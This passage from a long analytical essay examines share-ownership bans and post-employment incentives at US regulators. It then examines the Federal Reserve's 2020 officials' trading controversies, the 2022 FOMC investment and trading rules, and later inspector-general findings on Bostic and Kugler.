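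If the SEC was right, the rule was at fault, because it made employees sell before the public learned of an investigation and so passed their losses to whoever bought the shares. The records didn't identify employees or their jobs, so Rajgopal and White could not separate forced sales from deliberate misuse of information. They also could not tell how much money anyone had made. The study is good evidence that SEC staff sold at suspiciously good times, but it doesn't cover whether their shares influenced the SEC's decisions.

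Banning shares from the first day, as the NRC and FDA do, has an advantage over making officials sell when a conflict appears, because an employee who sells on joining an agency doesn't yet know its secrets. The bans don't completely stop officials from trading on inside information. Someone who inherits shares in a reactor company has 90 days to sell them, and may hear about a failed safety test in that time.

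The year after its investigation of judges, the *Wall Street Journal* examined the whole executive branch. Ballhaus, Mullins and colleagues (2022) found that more than 2,600 senior officials, over one in five of those at the 50 agencies examined, had disclosed investments in companies that were lobbying their agencies at the time. The reporters used more than 31,000 disclosure forms for 2016 to 2021, which listed about 315,000 trades, according to Truthout's *Thousands of Federal Officials Have Owned Stock in Companies They Govern*.

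These figures show how often officials could have had a conflict of interest. A company may lobby the Department of Defense about one contract while an official who owns its shares works on something unrelated, and many of the holdings were legal. The survey is therefore weaker evidence of wrongdoing than the *Journal*'s count of judges, who had personally handled the cases.

In one of the survey's examples, the FDA had improperly let an official own dozens of food and drug stocks despite a ban, according to Federal Times' *Thousands of federal officials own stock in regulated companies* (2022). A strict rule evidently doesn't help much if the ethics office approves violations.

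After the survey, two members of Congress, Pramila Jayapal and Elizabeth Warren, asked agencies' inspectors general to review the ethics rules. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Jayapal in *Jayapal, Warren Push Federal Watchdogs to Review Ethics Rules* (2023), they accepted that many of the officials had broken no law but accused them of violating the spirit of the law.

Financial advisers still cause mistakes. In March 2026 Troutman, an official at the Environmental Protection Agency, disclosed that an adviser had bought individual shares while moving his retirement savings to a new account (Troutman, 2026). The agency's ethics office noted that he consulted it as soon as he realised, and the note is not a finding that he broke any rule. The FDA warns applicants that its ban also covers professionally managed accounts, even if the employee has no say over the investments.

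None of this evidence tests whether a ban leads to better safety decisions. A good test would compare how the same reviewers treated similar applications before and after they had to sell their shares. For now, the case for the bans depends on the reasonable assumption that people sometimes favour their own investments, and on the fact that most employees lose little by not owning shares in a few hundred companies.

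### Later jobs in the industry

Under either ban, a regulator can still hope to work for a regulated company later. NRC staff need written permission before taking paid outside work from a licensee or applicant, but only while they are at the agency. After they leave, the general rules for former officials restrict whom they may lobby but mostly don't restrict who may pay them.

A future salary can be worth much more than a few shares. Suppose a drug reviewer could earn $130,000 a year more in industry and expects to work there for five years. If a friendly reputation raised the chance of getting such a job by 10 percentage points, it would be worth:

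0.10 × $130,000 × 5 = $65,000

A reviewer who instead owned $15,000 of a company's stock would lose $3,000 if a rejection cut the price by 20 percent. The ban removes this incentive, which is the smaller of the two.

Drug reviewers often move to industry. In a 2016 *BMJ* study, Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad traced 55 people who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs at the FDA between 2001 and 2010. Of the 26 who had left the agency, 15 went on to work or consult for drug companies. In 2018, the journalist Charles Piller reported in *Science* that 11 of 16 medical examiners who had left the agency were working or consulting for companies they had recently regulated.

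Both groups are small, and the figures are old. They predate April 2025, when the FDA cut roughly 3,500 jobs, according to DLA Piper's *2025 FDA in Focus and 2026 Outlook*. Many of the people who lost those jobs will have needed new employers, and drug companies are an obvious place to look.

It isn't clear that the prospect of such a job makes reviewers lenient. A company may prefer to hire someone known for finding every weakness in an application, since that person can fix the weaknesses before the FDA sees them. Reviewers who want these jobs therefore have a reason to be thorough. Leniency is a greater concern when one company is likely to be the main employer in a reviewer's specialty, because the reviewer may not want to offend it.

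A ban on later jobs would burden employees much more than a ban on shares. Someone who sells Eli Lilly stock can buy an index fund, but a specialist in drug trials who is barred from ever working for a drug company has few comparable alternatives. A paid waiting period of a year or two would be more realistic, and would work best for senior officials, whose value to a company depends partly on recent contacts.

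### Agencies that live on industry fees

Companies also pay for much of their own regulation. The NRC's fees for 2026 are meant to cover nearly all of its costs, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Clarifies What Counts as a Radioactive Materials Security Slipup*. Drug companies have paid fees to the FDA since 1992, and these now fund about two-thirds of its work on human drugs. The fee for a typical new drug application is more than $4 million.

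No reviewer personally receives this money, and the company pays whether or not the FDA approves the drug. The arrangement therefore avoids the worst feature of Mayor Pugh's court, which was that it earned nothing from an acquittal. It is more like the flat fees of the Mississippi justices, who depended on police officers and creditors to bring them cases. Drug companies have less power than those creditors did, because they can't take an application for the American market to a rival regulator. But they negotiate the fees with the FDA every five years, before Congress renews them, and the agreements include targets for how quickly the agency reviews applications.

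The deadlines may influence reviewers more than the fees do. Like the bonus per report in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, they reward something easy to count, and a missed deadline is more visible than a missed side effect. But faster approval of a good drug also helps patients, and the FDA used the fees to hire more reviewers, so some of the extra speed came from extra staff rather than less care.

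Fee funding is a bigger concern for the heads of an agency than for its reviewers because the heads, like the mayor in *Ward*, are responsible for both the decisions and the budget. A share ban does not address this, since even an official with no investments wants the agency to be able to pay its staff.

### The objection about recruitment

The FDA's drug centre tells applicants that the ban might affect their decision to work there. Someone from outside the industry with savings in broad funds will hardly notice the ban. It is most likely to deter people who have valuable industry experience and hold much of their wealth in a former employer's shares.

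Private shares are the hardest to deal with. A scientist who helped found a biotechnology company may own stock worth $2 million on paper that nobody will buy until the company is sold or listed. The FDA's exception for employee benefits might let the scientist keep the stock, but the recusals could rule out most of the work the agency wanted the scientist to do. A waiver at the NRC would have much the same result.

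The ban also covers spouses, who may work in the same field. If an NRC reactor engineer's husband works for a reactor developer, his salary usually doesn't break the rule, but shares in the company are a problem, and start-ups often pay partly in shares. If he turns them down, the household loses income because of his spouse's job.

Nobody knows how many good candidates the bans turn away. Losing them matters more at the FDA since the job cuts of 2025, which delayed some product reviews. But the alternative is to let a scientist with $2 million of a company's stock work on that company's application. Few patients would accept that, so in practice people with large holdings have to choose between selling their shares and staying out of the decisions.

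## The Federal Reserve's 2020 trades and the rules that followed

The Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, can move the price of almost anything its officials might invest in, whereas a reactor reviewer's decision affects the share prices of a few companies. In 2020, when the Fed was rescuing the financial markets, its officials could still buy and sell most shares freely, and several made large trades.

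The Fed consists of a Board of Governors in Washington and 12 regional Reserve Banks, each with its own president. The governors and presidents set interest rates together on the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which normally meets eight times a year. All 12 presidents join the discussion, but only five vote at a time.

The rules at the time dealt with the most obvious conflicts of interest. Officials with access to confidential FOMC information could not own shares in banks or in the main dealers in government securities. Reserve Bank presidents could hold at most $50,000 of Treasury bonds and notes. A trading blackout ran from the second Saturday before each FOMC meeting to the meeting's last day, and officials were supposed to keep anything they bought for at least 30 days. But the rules still allowed a president to buy $1 million of Amazon shares three weeks before a meeting and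 sell them three weeks after it.

### The trades beside the Fed's decisions

Carroll, who led investigations for the Fed's inspector general, traced the trades of two Reserve Bank presidents, Robert Kaplan of Dallas and Eric Rosengren of Boston. Carroll's companion report, *Report of Investigation on the Closing of 22-0028-I Board Trading Activity* (2024), covers the trades of the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, and its vice chair, Richard Clarida. Disclosure forms give amounts only as ranges, so most of the figures below are ranges.

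| Date | The Fed and the markets | Officials' trades |
|---|---|---|
| December 11, 2019 | Second day of an FOMC meeting | A Powell family trust sells $132,000 to $380,000 of funds |
| January 2 to February 20, 2020 | | Rosengren makes ten purchases of mortgage investment companies |
| February 24 | Markets are volatile as Covid-19 spreads | Clarida sells at least $1.35 million of share funds |
| February 27 | | Clarida moves $1 million to $5 million from a bond fund into a share fund, and buys $1 million to $5 million of another |
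| February 28 | Powell says the Fed is ready to support the economy | |
| March 15 | The FOMC says it will buy at least $500 billion of Treasury securities and $200 billion of mortgage securities | |
| March 17 to 19 | | Kaplan trades, including in stock index securities |
| March 23 | The Fed announces extensive new support, and the S&P 500 share index reaches its low | Ethics staff ask officials to stop trading |
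| April 9 | The Fed announces a programme to lend up to $500 billion to states and cities | Powell owns municipal bonds but does not trade them |
| May 1 | | Kaplan trades on the day after the voluntary pause ends |
| May 4 to December 29 | | Rosengren makes 32 more trades in mortgage investment companies |
| October 1 | | Powell sells $1 million to $5 million of a share index fund |

### Kaplan's shares and options

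Kaplan, a former vice chairman of Goldman Sachs, voted on the FOMC in 2020. He held 27 investments worth more than $1 million each and made trades of more than $1 million in 22 shares or funds, including Apple, Amazon and Chevron, according to Fox Business' *Dallas Fed’s Robert Kaplan was an active buyer and seller of stocks*.

Saraiva and Torres (2024) point out in *The 2 Fed officials who traded stocks and assets during the pandemic* that his trades from March 17 to 19 came only days before the Fed's largest announcement. The FOMC had brought its March meeting forward to March 15, which apparently ended the usual blackout before he traded. A blackout tied to meetings works badly in a crisis, when officials make major decisions between meetings.

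Some Reserve Bank presidents raised the problem with the Fed's ethics staff, who asked officials on March 23 to consider avoiding unnecessary trades. None of the four officials traded between then and April 30, when the pause ended.

Kaplan traded again the next day. Martens and Martens (2024) note in their blog post *Robert Kaplan Was Heavily Trading on May 1, 2020* that he also went on television that morning and predicted 20 percent unemployment. The rate peaked at 14.8 percent. A gloomy forecast would help someone betting on a fall in share prices, but the list of trading dates that Carroll published doesn't show whether Kaplan was buying or selling, so we can't tell from it whether he profited from the forecast.

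Kaplan also sold options. The seller of a call option on General Electric shares, for example, must sell the shares at an agreed price whenever the buyer asks for them. Buyers asked Kaplan for shares on June 9 and December 9, both during blackout periods. Carroll found no violation because Kaplan had committed to the sales before the blackouts began.

Kaplan wrote "multiple" on his disclosure form in place of the dates of his trades, as he had done since 2015. In 2021 the Board's ethics staff recommended adding the dates, partly to answer any question about trading during blackouts. The Dallas bank's general counsel replied that Kaplan did not have time to add them before the deadline. She had a separate list of the dates, which the bank would release on request, but she did not send it to the Board because public disclosure law might then have applied to it.

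The general counsel had checked the list herself and found no blackout violations. According to Martens and Martens, she was also the bank's ethics officer, and its bylaws let Kaplan dismiss her at will. Without tenure, she would have been in a weak position to question him.

Carroll concluded that Kaplan had broken no trading rule. But because of the missing dates and options, when the Fed was taking emergency action, Kaplan appeared to have a conflict of interest and to be acting on confidential information. Kaplan has maintained that he followed all the Fed's ethical standards.

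### Rosengren's mortgage investments

Rosengren traded much smaller amounts, in investments more closely tied to what the Fed was doing. He bought shares in four real estate investment trusts (REITs), companies that hold property or mortgages. All four invested heavily in mortgage-backed securities guaranteed by government-backed agencies such as Fannie Mae. These securities are bonds paid from homeowners' mortgage payments, and the Fed was buying the same kind.

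Fed purchases tend to raise the price of these bonds, and borrowing magnifies the effect on a REIT's shareholders. If a REIT has borrowed $7 for every $1 of shareholders' money, a 1 percent rise in the price of its bonds increases the value of the shareholders' stake by 8 percent, ignoring any hedges.

Rosengren owned one of these REITs at the start of 2020 and four by the end. Of his 42 trades in them that year, 38 were purchases. The four largest, each between $50,001 and $250,000, all came in February, before the FOMC decided to buy mortgage securities. The timing is some evidence against foreknowledge, since mortgage REITs lost much of their value in March. The 28 purchases he made after April are harder to defend, because the Fed's programme was public by then and he was helping to decide policy while adding to investments that could gain from it.

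He left 15 of the 42 trades off his disclosure form. He also reported a sale on September 20 and a purchase on December 20 that don't appear in his brokerage records. Both dates were Sundays, so he probably misdated trades he made on September 2 and December 28. His forms for 2018 and 2019 had omissions too. These errors look more like carelessness than concealment, because he reported many other trades in the same companies.

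The Boston bank's lawyers checked Rosengren's disclosure form only for banned investments and trades during blackouts. The Board's ethics official acknowledged receiving the form and did not flag the real estate investment trusts (REITs) either. Bank staff reviewed his 14 public speeches in 2020 without raising a concern, although one in October cited REIT share prices as a sign of trouble in commercial real estate. According to a Board official, Rosengren later described his REIT trading as a "blind spot".

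Carroll found that the trades and the faulty form created an appearance of a conflict of interest, but found no violation of the law or the Fed's rules. Rosengren declined to be interviewed.

### Clarida's sale and repurchase

Clarida's *Public Financial Disclosure Report* (2021) listed his purchases of February 27 but not his sales three days earlier, so he appeared to have moved money from bonds into shares the day before Powell promised support. In December 2021 he filed an amended form that included the sales. Central Banking's *Fed’s Clarida reveals large pre-pandemic equities trades* reported that he had sold $1 million to $5 million of one share fund on February 24, along with smaller amounts of others. He then bought a similar amount of the same fund on February 27, according to Bloomberg.

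The market fell about 7 percent between Monday and Thursday. If the fund fell as much, someone who sold $1 million of it on Monday could buy back the same number of shares on Thursday for about $930,000.

Clarida told investigators that he and his wife had sold shares because they wanted cash available in an uncertain week, and that they had no plan yet to buy them back. By Thursday they thought shares were cheap and felt optimistic about the economy. He said he had prepared his form by comparing what they owned at the end of each year, so a sale followed by a repurchase didn't appear.

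Carroll found this explanation consistent with the brokerage records and market conditions. The timing also partly supports Clarida, since share prices did not reach their low until March 23, and someone who knew a rescue was coming might have waited longer to buy. But his trades show a gap in the old 30-day rule, which stopped officials from quickly selling what they had bought but let them quickly buy back what they had sold.

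### Powell's trust, index fund and municipal bonds

The Powell trades in December 2019 fell inside a blackout. Powell's wife was the trustee of a family trust that had to give money to charity every December. On December 9 she told the trust's financial advisers that she was writing the cheques, and on December 11 they sold funds to cover them. The advisers had marked December 11 as a blackout date in their calendar and later called the sale an oversight. The rule covered only trades an official knowingly made, and Carroll found no evidence that Powell or his wife knew about the timing.

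The American Prospect revealed that Powell had sold shares in an index fund on October 1, 2020, shortly before share prices fell. A Bloomberg Opinion columnist thought the sale unremarkable because Powell owned mostly passive funds and seldom made large trades. A single sale of a fund covering the whole market is weak evidence of wrongdoing.

There was more reason to question his municipal bonds, because he owned between about $1.45 million and $3.05 million of them, from 26 states, cities and other public bodies, when the Fed set up its programme to lend to states and cities. He had bought them before the pandemic and didn't trade them in 2020. The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, objects that he bought shares in two municipal bond funds that year.

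### How disclosure led to resignations

None of this became public until September 2021, when reporters obtained the Reserve Bank presidents' forms for 2020. At the time, the banks did not have to post the forms online, though Dallas and Boston provided them on request.

Kaplan and Rosengren soon promised to sell their shares, as The Bond Buyer's *Fed's Kaplan, Rosengren to sell all stocks amid ethics concerns* reported. On September 27 both announced they were leaving. Kaplan said that attention to his finances risked "becoming a distraction", according to Fortune (2021), while Rosengren cited his health. On October 4 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate possible insider trading. Hours later the Fed said it was arranging a review by its inspector general, Banking Dive reported.

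Clarida's amended form led to new criticism in January 2022, and he became the third official to resign, according to Banker & Tradesman. He left on January 14, about two weeks before his term on the Board was due to end. Powell stayed and began a second term as chair that May.

In July 2022, the inspector general cleared Powell and Clarida of breaking any rules, and Clarida said he was "gratified by the conclusions", Fortune (2022) reported. The inspector general did not release detailed findings on all four men until January 2024, when he described the Fed's old rules as too weak to support public confidence.

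Disclosure therefore led to consequences that the rules did not. Kathryn Judge, a law professor at Columbia University, told Saraiva and Torres that the public and an official's peers may not clear someone whom an inspector general has cleared, and that this can act as a check on weak ethics rules. But the check was slow, because some of the trades were 18 months old before anyone outside the Fed could question them.

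### Why the conflict-of-interest law did not apply

Section 208, the criminal conflict-of-interest statute, covered all four officials whenever they worked on a particular matter. Carroll accepted that Rosengren had participated personally and substantially in the decision to buy mortgage securities, even though he had no vote that year. But after consulting the Office of Government Ethics, the inspector general's office concluded that the purchases were not a particular matter because they, like the Fed's emergency lending programmes, were a broad policy aimed at a large and diverse group of people.

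This classification probably decided the outcome for Rosengren. If the decision had counted as a particular matter, his reported holdings of more than $50,000 in each of three REITs would have been too large for the small-holding exemption. He would probably have had to get a waiver, sell the shares or recuse himself.

The classification is defensible. The FOMC was trying to keep the mortgage market working for millions of borrowers, and banks, pension funds and many other investors also owned these bonds, so the decision was more like a safety rule for every employer than a rule for meat-packing plants. But a few companies owned little else, and their shareholders had an unusually direct interest in the result.

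The same reasoning is less persuasive for the programme that lent to states and cities. The Office of Government Ethics agreed that neither the programme's design nor its operation was a particular matter. Designing a programme open to every state is clearly broad policy, but a decision to lend to one state looks much like a contract with a named party, which is a standard example of a particular matter. Powell owned between $50,001 and $100,000 of Illinois bonds, for example, so a decision on a loan to Illinois would have directly raised the question of whether it was a particular matter.

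Extending § 208 to all monetary policy would not be a good solution, because its main remedy is recusal. Interest rates affect the value of shares, bonds, houses and savings, so every FOMC member has some financial interest in every decision. If they all recused themselves, nobody could set rates. A judge who owns shares in an oil company can leave that company's case to a colleague, but central bankers' conflicts have to be reduced in advance, by limiting what they own and when they trade.

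Insider trading law is a separate question because it concerns trading on secret information rather than taking part in a decision. The inspector general's office consulted government experts and found too little evidence to refer any of the four to law enforcement for further investigation.

### Criticism of the inquiry

Martens and Martens argue that the inspector general's investigation was too narrow. Carroll tested Kaplan's trades mainly against the Fed's rules and § 208. His report doesn't state how much money Kaplan made or examine whether he had used S&P 500 futures (contracts that gain or lose with the share index) to bet on a fall. They say Kaplan's forms list trades of more than $1 million in such futures. They are wrong that the report doesn't mention a referral, because a footnote explains the decision not to make one.

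The omission of profits and losses is a weakness. Investigators had Kaplan's brokerage statements and could have reported whether he bought or sold on each date, which would have let readers compare the trades with the Fed's announcements. Without that information, the finding that he broke no rule mostly shows what the rules allowed.

Other critics question the inspector general's independence. Saraiva and Torres report that the Fed's chair chooses him, that he reports to the Board, and that his pay is based on the salaries of Board officials he may have to investigate. Aaron Klein of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told them that someone in that position would find it hard to investigate people who report to the chair. Warren and Senator Rick Scott have proposed that the president appoint the inspector general, with the Senate's approval.

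The inspector general, Mark Bialek, insisted that his office had investigated independently and thoroughly. He said he had withheld details in 2022 to protect related investigations, according to American Banker's *Warren slams Fed inspector general for handling of trading scandals*. The detailed reports criticise the Fed's rules and both Reserve Bank presidents, and no one has shown that he treated Powell leniently. But *Tumey* required no proof of actual bias, and by that standard the critics have a good case for changing how the Fed's inspector general is appointed and paid.

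### The rules adopted in 2022

The Fed announced new rules in October 2021, weeks after the first reports. The FOMC adopted them unanimously the following February, and most took effect on May 1, 2022, according to the Federal Reserve's *FOMC formally adopts comprehensive new rules for investment and trading activity* (2022). The current text is in the Federal Reserve's *FOMC Policy on Investment and Trading for Committee Participants* (2022), which the committee reaffirmed in January 2026.

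The strictest rules cover the governors, Reserve Bank presidents and their deputies, research directors, and other senior staff who regularly advise on monetary policy. They also cover these officials' spouses and minor children, and any trust that an official or spouse controls.

These people may not own:

- Treasury bonds and notes, or securities guaranteed by federal agencies, including funds that concentrate in either
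- bonds of any individual company, state or city
- cryptocurrencies, commodities or foreign currencies held as investments
- options, futures and other derivatives

They also may not bet on share prices falling or borrow money to buy securities. New officials have six months to sell any banned investments.

Public officials who want to avoid conflicts of interest are usually advised to hold government bonds, and a nuclear regulator can safely put everything into them. Fed officials, however, are banned from owning Treasury bonds, whose price depends directly on FOMC decisions. They may own short-term Treasury bills but must hold them until they mature.

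Officials may not buy shares in individual companies, or funds that concentrate on one industry or one foreign country. They can still buy broad share funds. They must keep almost anything they buy for at least a year.

Before most trades, an official must give the ethics office at least 45 days' notice and obtain pre-clearance. The notice specifies the investment, the amount and a window of no more than seven days for the trade. The official can't withdraw it, because otherwise they could file notices for every week and carry out only the trades that had turned out to be profitable. The Federal Reserve's *FAQs* also rule out orders that take effect only if the price reaches a certain level, since these would give the official another way to back out.

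The rules include two blackout periods. One surrounds FOMC meetings and now lasts until the end of the day after the meeting. The other applies during "financial market stress", and the Board's general counsel decides when it begins and ends after consulting the chair. This second blackout is compulsory, unlike the equivalent pause in 2020, but it could still come too late. The 2020 pause came on the same day as the Fed's largest announcement.

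Regular automatic trades, such as monthly payments into a pension plan, don't need separate approval once the ethics office has cleared the plan. Officials can get a waiver in "unusual and exigent circumstances". Reserve Bank presidents must now report individual trades as promptly as governors do, and their banks must publish the reports.

All staff with access to the FOMC's confidential information, a much wider group, are also banned from betting on the committee's decisions, whether on prediction markets or elsewhere.

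### One sale under the new rules

Suppose today's rules had applied in 2020. On February 24, an official decides to sell $100,000 of an index fund bought in 2018 and files a notice that day. The sale can happen no earlier than 45 days later, on April 9, so the official chooses a window from April 9 to 15. That window ends before the blackout for the April 28 and 29 FOMC meeting, which lasts from April 18 to 30. The ethics officer clears the sale on March 2.

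In mid-March the Fed declares a period of market stress. Officials can no longer file notices or make trades that don't already have clearance. But this sale has clearance, so the official must complete it between April 9 and 15, even if share prices have fallen and the official would now rather keep the fund. If the ethics officer had taken until April to approve it, the official could not have sold until the stress period ended.

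The delay protects honest officials as well as the public. April 9 was also the day the Fed announced its lending programme for states and cities. A sale that day would look suspicious on a disclosure form, but the official would have committed to it more than six weeks earlier, when nobody at the Fed was planning such a programme.

The 45-day delay is less useful against information that stays secret for longer. An official who knows in January that the FOMC is likely to change course in April could still file a notice in time to trade before the change. The official also keeps some choice over timing, because a seven-day window usually includes five trading days.

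### Which of the 2020 trades the rules would have stopped

| Trade | Under the present rules |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's purchases of individual shares | Banned |
| Kaplan's sales of shares he had owned for more than a year | Allowed with notice and pre-clearance |
| Kaplan's options | Banned |
| Rosengren's purchases of mortgage REITs | Banned |
| Clarida's sale and repurchase of share funds | Possible only if he had given notice of both by mid-January |
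| The Powell trust's sales in December 2019 | Still banned by the blackout, and now subject to pre-clearance |
| Powell's sale of an index fund in October 2020 | Allowed with notice by August 17, outside a stress period |
| Powell's ownership of municipal bonds | Banned |

Rosengren would also have had to sell any of his REITs that had a stated policy of concentrating in agency securities. Clarida's main obstacle would have been the notice requirement. He would have had to file by January 10 to sell on February 24, and by January 13 to buy on February 27, weeks before the market fell. He could not have sold one of the funds at all, because he had bought it on December 31.

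The Powell trust traded during a blackout by mistake, not because a rule was missing. Pre-clearance would probably have prevented this, since the advisers would have needed approval for the trading date and an ethics officer would have noticed that it fell in the blackout.

The rules directly affected Powell's municipal bond holdings. On June 30, 2022, he sold between about $1.2 million and $2.5 million of the bonds in 22 transactions, according to The Bond Buyer's *Powell sells muni holdings as new Fed ethics rules take effect*.

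### What officials may still own

The largest gap in the rules is that officials may keep individual shares they owned when they took the job, except bank shares and others that separate rules forbid. They may also keep shares they inherit. Under these rules, Kaplan could not have bought more Apple or Amazon shares, but he could have kept the ones he had while voting on interest rates.

An official can have a financial interest in a decision without trading. If a rate cut raises share prices by 2 percent, an official with $10 million of shares gains $200,000. The notice and blackout rules, which are mainly designed to prevent officials from trading on secret information, have no effect on this interest.

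Forcing officials to move into broad funds would not remove this interest either, because a rate cut raises the value of those funds too. It would help when the Fed's decision favours particular companies or industries, as some emergency programmes may. The NRC and the FDA both make staff give up banned shares they already own, so the Fed could do the same. This would cost Reserve Bank employees more than Board employees, who can apply for certificates of divestiture to defer capital gains tax. Reserve Bank employees can't get these certificates and would owe the tax immediately.

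The rules also exempt shares and options that a spouse receives from an employer, and the exemption continues after the spouse leaves the job. A governor's husband who works for a technology company can therefore accept new shares every year and reinvest the dividends in more of them. The Fed's exemption is easier on two-career couples than the NRC's ban, but a couple may end up with most of their wealth in one company while one of them sets interest rates.

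## How the Federal Reserve's rules have worked since 2022

The 2022 rules ban most of the kinds of trades that embarrassed the Fed in 2020, but they work only if someone notices when an official breaks them. For at least the first year, the Fed was poorly equipped to detect violations.

### Disclosure forms taken on trust

The Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (OIG) evaluated the new rules in *The Board Can Further Enhance the Design and Effectiveness ...* (April 2023). It found that the Board and most Reserve Banks did not compare officials' disclosure forms with their brokerage statements. The Board's ethics officers compared the forms with the officials' own pre-clearance requests, so an official who bought shares without requesting pre-clearance and then left them off the form would have passed the check.

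Board officials pointed out that federal ethics rules let reviewers take a form at "face value" unless something is obviously missing. One official thought collecting statements might not be worth the cost. Another said the Board had no problem that would justify collecting them. That argument is weak, because without the statements the Board could not reliably tell whether it had a problem. It learned that trades were missing from one former governor's 2020 form, evidently Clarida's, only because he reported them himself.

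The New York Fed already did much more. It required about 2,400 employees, 82 percent of its staff, to get approval before trading. Their brokers sent the bank daily data, or the employees uploaded statements, and software checked these records for banned investments and unapproved trades.

The Federal Reserve OIG also questioned whether the strictest rules covered enough people. In September 2022 they applied to 61 officials, plus their spouses and minor children. Only 44 of the 89 people who attended that month's FOMC meeting were covered. Yet 291 people could open a document, released five days before each meeting, that set out three policy options for the committee. People not covered by the strictest rules had to observe the blackout around meetings, but most did not need approval to trade.

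The Board also had no formal process for deciding how to penalize a Reserve Bank official who broke the rules, and several officials didn't know whose job it was to decide. The Board accepted all six of the evaluation's recommendations.

### Brokerage statements and bets on interest rates

The current policy requires the FOMC's general counsel to collect brokerage statements from everyone subject to the strictest rules, and from a sample of other staff who know the committee's most sensitive information. The counsel must also collect the statements of their spouses and dependent children. The Federal Reserve adopted this requirement between the April 2023 evaluation and January 27, 2026, when the FOMC reaffirmed the policy. The most likely date is January 30, 2024, when a set of amendments took effect.

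The explicit ban on betting on FOMC decisions was also in force by January 2026. It probably dates from the same period, since the evaluation's detailed summary of the earlier rules does not include it. The ban also covers spouses and minor children, and a related rule bars the same people from holding derivatives tied to short-term interest rates.

A prediction market offers an unusually direct way to profit from a leak. Suppose a contract costs 60 cents and pays $1 if the Fed cuts rates. Someone who knows that a cut is coming can spend $10,000 on 16,667 contracts and make a profit of about $6,667. If they bought shares instead, they would also have to guess how the market will react. Brokerage statements may not show the bet, because a prediction market account need not be with a broker.

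Staff outside the strictest rules must now hold a security for at least 45 days, up from 30. The Fed must collect the statements of a sample of these staff, but the policy does not set the sample's size. If the Fed chose 10 percent at random each year, someone who broke the rules every year for five years would have a 41 percent chance of being sampled at least once.

Disclosure forms also need to be checked against the collected statements, and the Board had promised a process for this by the middle of 2024. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) still listed both recommendations on the subject as unfinished at the end of March 2026, although the Board had completed the other four.

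### Bostic's managed accounts

In October 2022 Raphael Bostic, president of the Atlanta Fed since 2017, disclosed that outside managers had traded for him during blackout periods, and Powell asked the inspector general to investigate. *Report of Investigation on the Closing of 23-0020-I* (Carroll, 2024) counted 154 such trades between March 2018 and March 2023, all but one worth $50,000 or less.

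Bostic kept most of his money in accounts where a manager makes the same trades for many clients. Neither he nor his personal advisers could choose or time a trade. He believed this protected him from any suspicion of using confidential information. To keep his distance, he shredded the monthly statements and looked at his accounts online only when he needed year-end figures.

Under the blackout rule, officials should not "knowingly" trade during a blackout, and Bostic argued that he hadn't known about the trades. Carroll rejected this for two reasons. First, Bostic knew that such trades could happen, because he had chosen accounts that were traded without regard to the Fed's calendar. He told investigators that trades he wasn't directing could "happen whenever they happen". Second, he had avoided finding out about the trades, although he could have seen them in the statements. Carroll drew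 on civil statutes and court rulings to treat deliberate ignorance as a form of knowledge.

Carroll had been more lenient about a sale the Powell family trust made during a blackout. But the trust's advisers were tracking the blackout dates and made one mistake, while Bostic's accounts had no way to avoid trading during blackouts.

The Fed's rules allow a broker to carry out an order during a blackout if the official gave the order before the blackout began. Carroll excused 99 trades that a broker made while moving Bostic's portfolio to a new firm, because Bostic had approved the move beforehand. Giving a manager permission to trade at any time does not count as approving a particular transaction. The Board's ethics office had warned in early 2018, a month before the first of the 154 trades, that people with managed accounts remain responsible for the trades made in them.

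Bostic's defence has some merit, because if he could not influence the trades, neither could his confidential knowledge, and Carroll found no evidence that it did. But outsiders can't easily tell whether that knowledge played a part. On March 24 and 25, 2020, just after the Fed's largest announcement and the low point for share prices, Bostic's accounts made 38 trades, including 29 purchases, mostly of share funds. A manager rebalancing a portfolio would buy shares after such a fall, but so would an official who knew how far the Fed was prepared to go.

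### Which rules Bostic broke

Most of Bostic's breaches were of the old rules.

| Breach | Before May 1, 2022 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Trades in compulsory blackouts | 72 | 22 |
| Trades in the voluntary pause of spring 2020 | 60 | None |
| Treasury funds above the old $50,000 limit | From June 2021 | Until he sold them on June 9, 2022 |
| Trades left off disclosure forms | 288 for 2017 to 2020, and 17 for 2021 | Smaller errors on the 2022 form |
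| Trades that differed from their pre-clearance | No such rule | Two breaches, involving four trades |

Of the 154 trades, 94 broke a compulsory rule. Officials made the other 60 when ethics staff had only asked them to consider not trading, so including those in the total is slightly harsh.

Of the 22 later trades, 21 took place on May 2, 2022, the day after most of the new rules took effect and two months before pre-clearance began. The old blackout would have banned them too. The other trade was a sale of less than $1,000 of a fund in March 2023. Bostic's accounts had sold a small amount of the same fund on the second Monday of March in every year since 2018, so a few old statements would have been enough to predict the sale.

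The pre-clearance breaches were clerical errors. In October 2022 Bostic received two emails a minute apart with identically named attachments. He submitted the 24 trades listed in the second attachment, which was out of date, so three of them did not go ahead as approved. In January 2024 he got approval to buy $2,370 of a fund when he meant 2,370 shares, which cost $39,792.30. He reported that mistake himself.

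Bostic's disclosure forms for 2017 to 2020 listed no securities trades, although his holdings changed every year. Carroll thought the Atlanta Fed's ethics officer could have noticed this by 2019. The Board's ethics official noticed it in 2022, the first year that official had to approve Reserve Bank presidents' forms. A second reviewer from outside the bank was apparently enough to uncover the problem, even without brokerage statements. By August 2022, Bostic had moved his money to an account whose manager had to follow the Fed's rules.

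Bostic stayed in office after the findings came out in September 2024. A Fed spokeswoman said at the time that the Board was reviewing them, Fortune (2024) reported. The chair of the Atlanta Fed's board of directors said the directors took the issues seriously.

### Kugler and her husband's shares

Adriana Kugler's case is a clearer test of the new rules because she became a governor in September 2023 and they applied throughout her time at the Fed. According to Gulf Times, she disclosed in 2024 that her husband had made four purchases of shares in Apple and the restaurant chain Cava, which broke the rules.

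CNN reported that the Fed gave Kugler ethics training that October, after its ethics staff had referred a problem to the inspector general. Before the FOMC meeting of July 2025, she asked for a waiver from the trading blackout to deal with "impermissible holdings". Powell refused. Kugler missed the meeting and resigned effective August 8.

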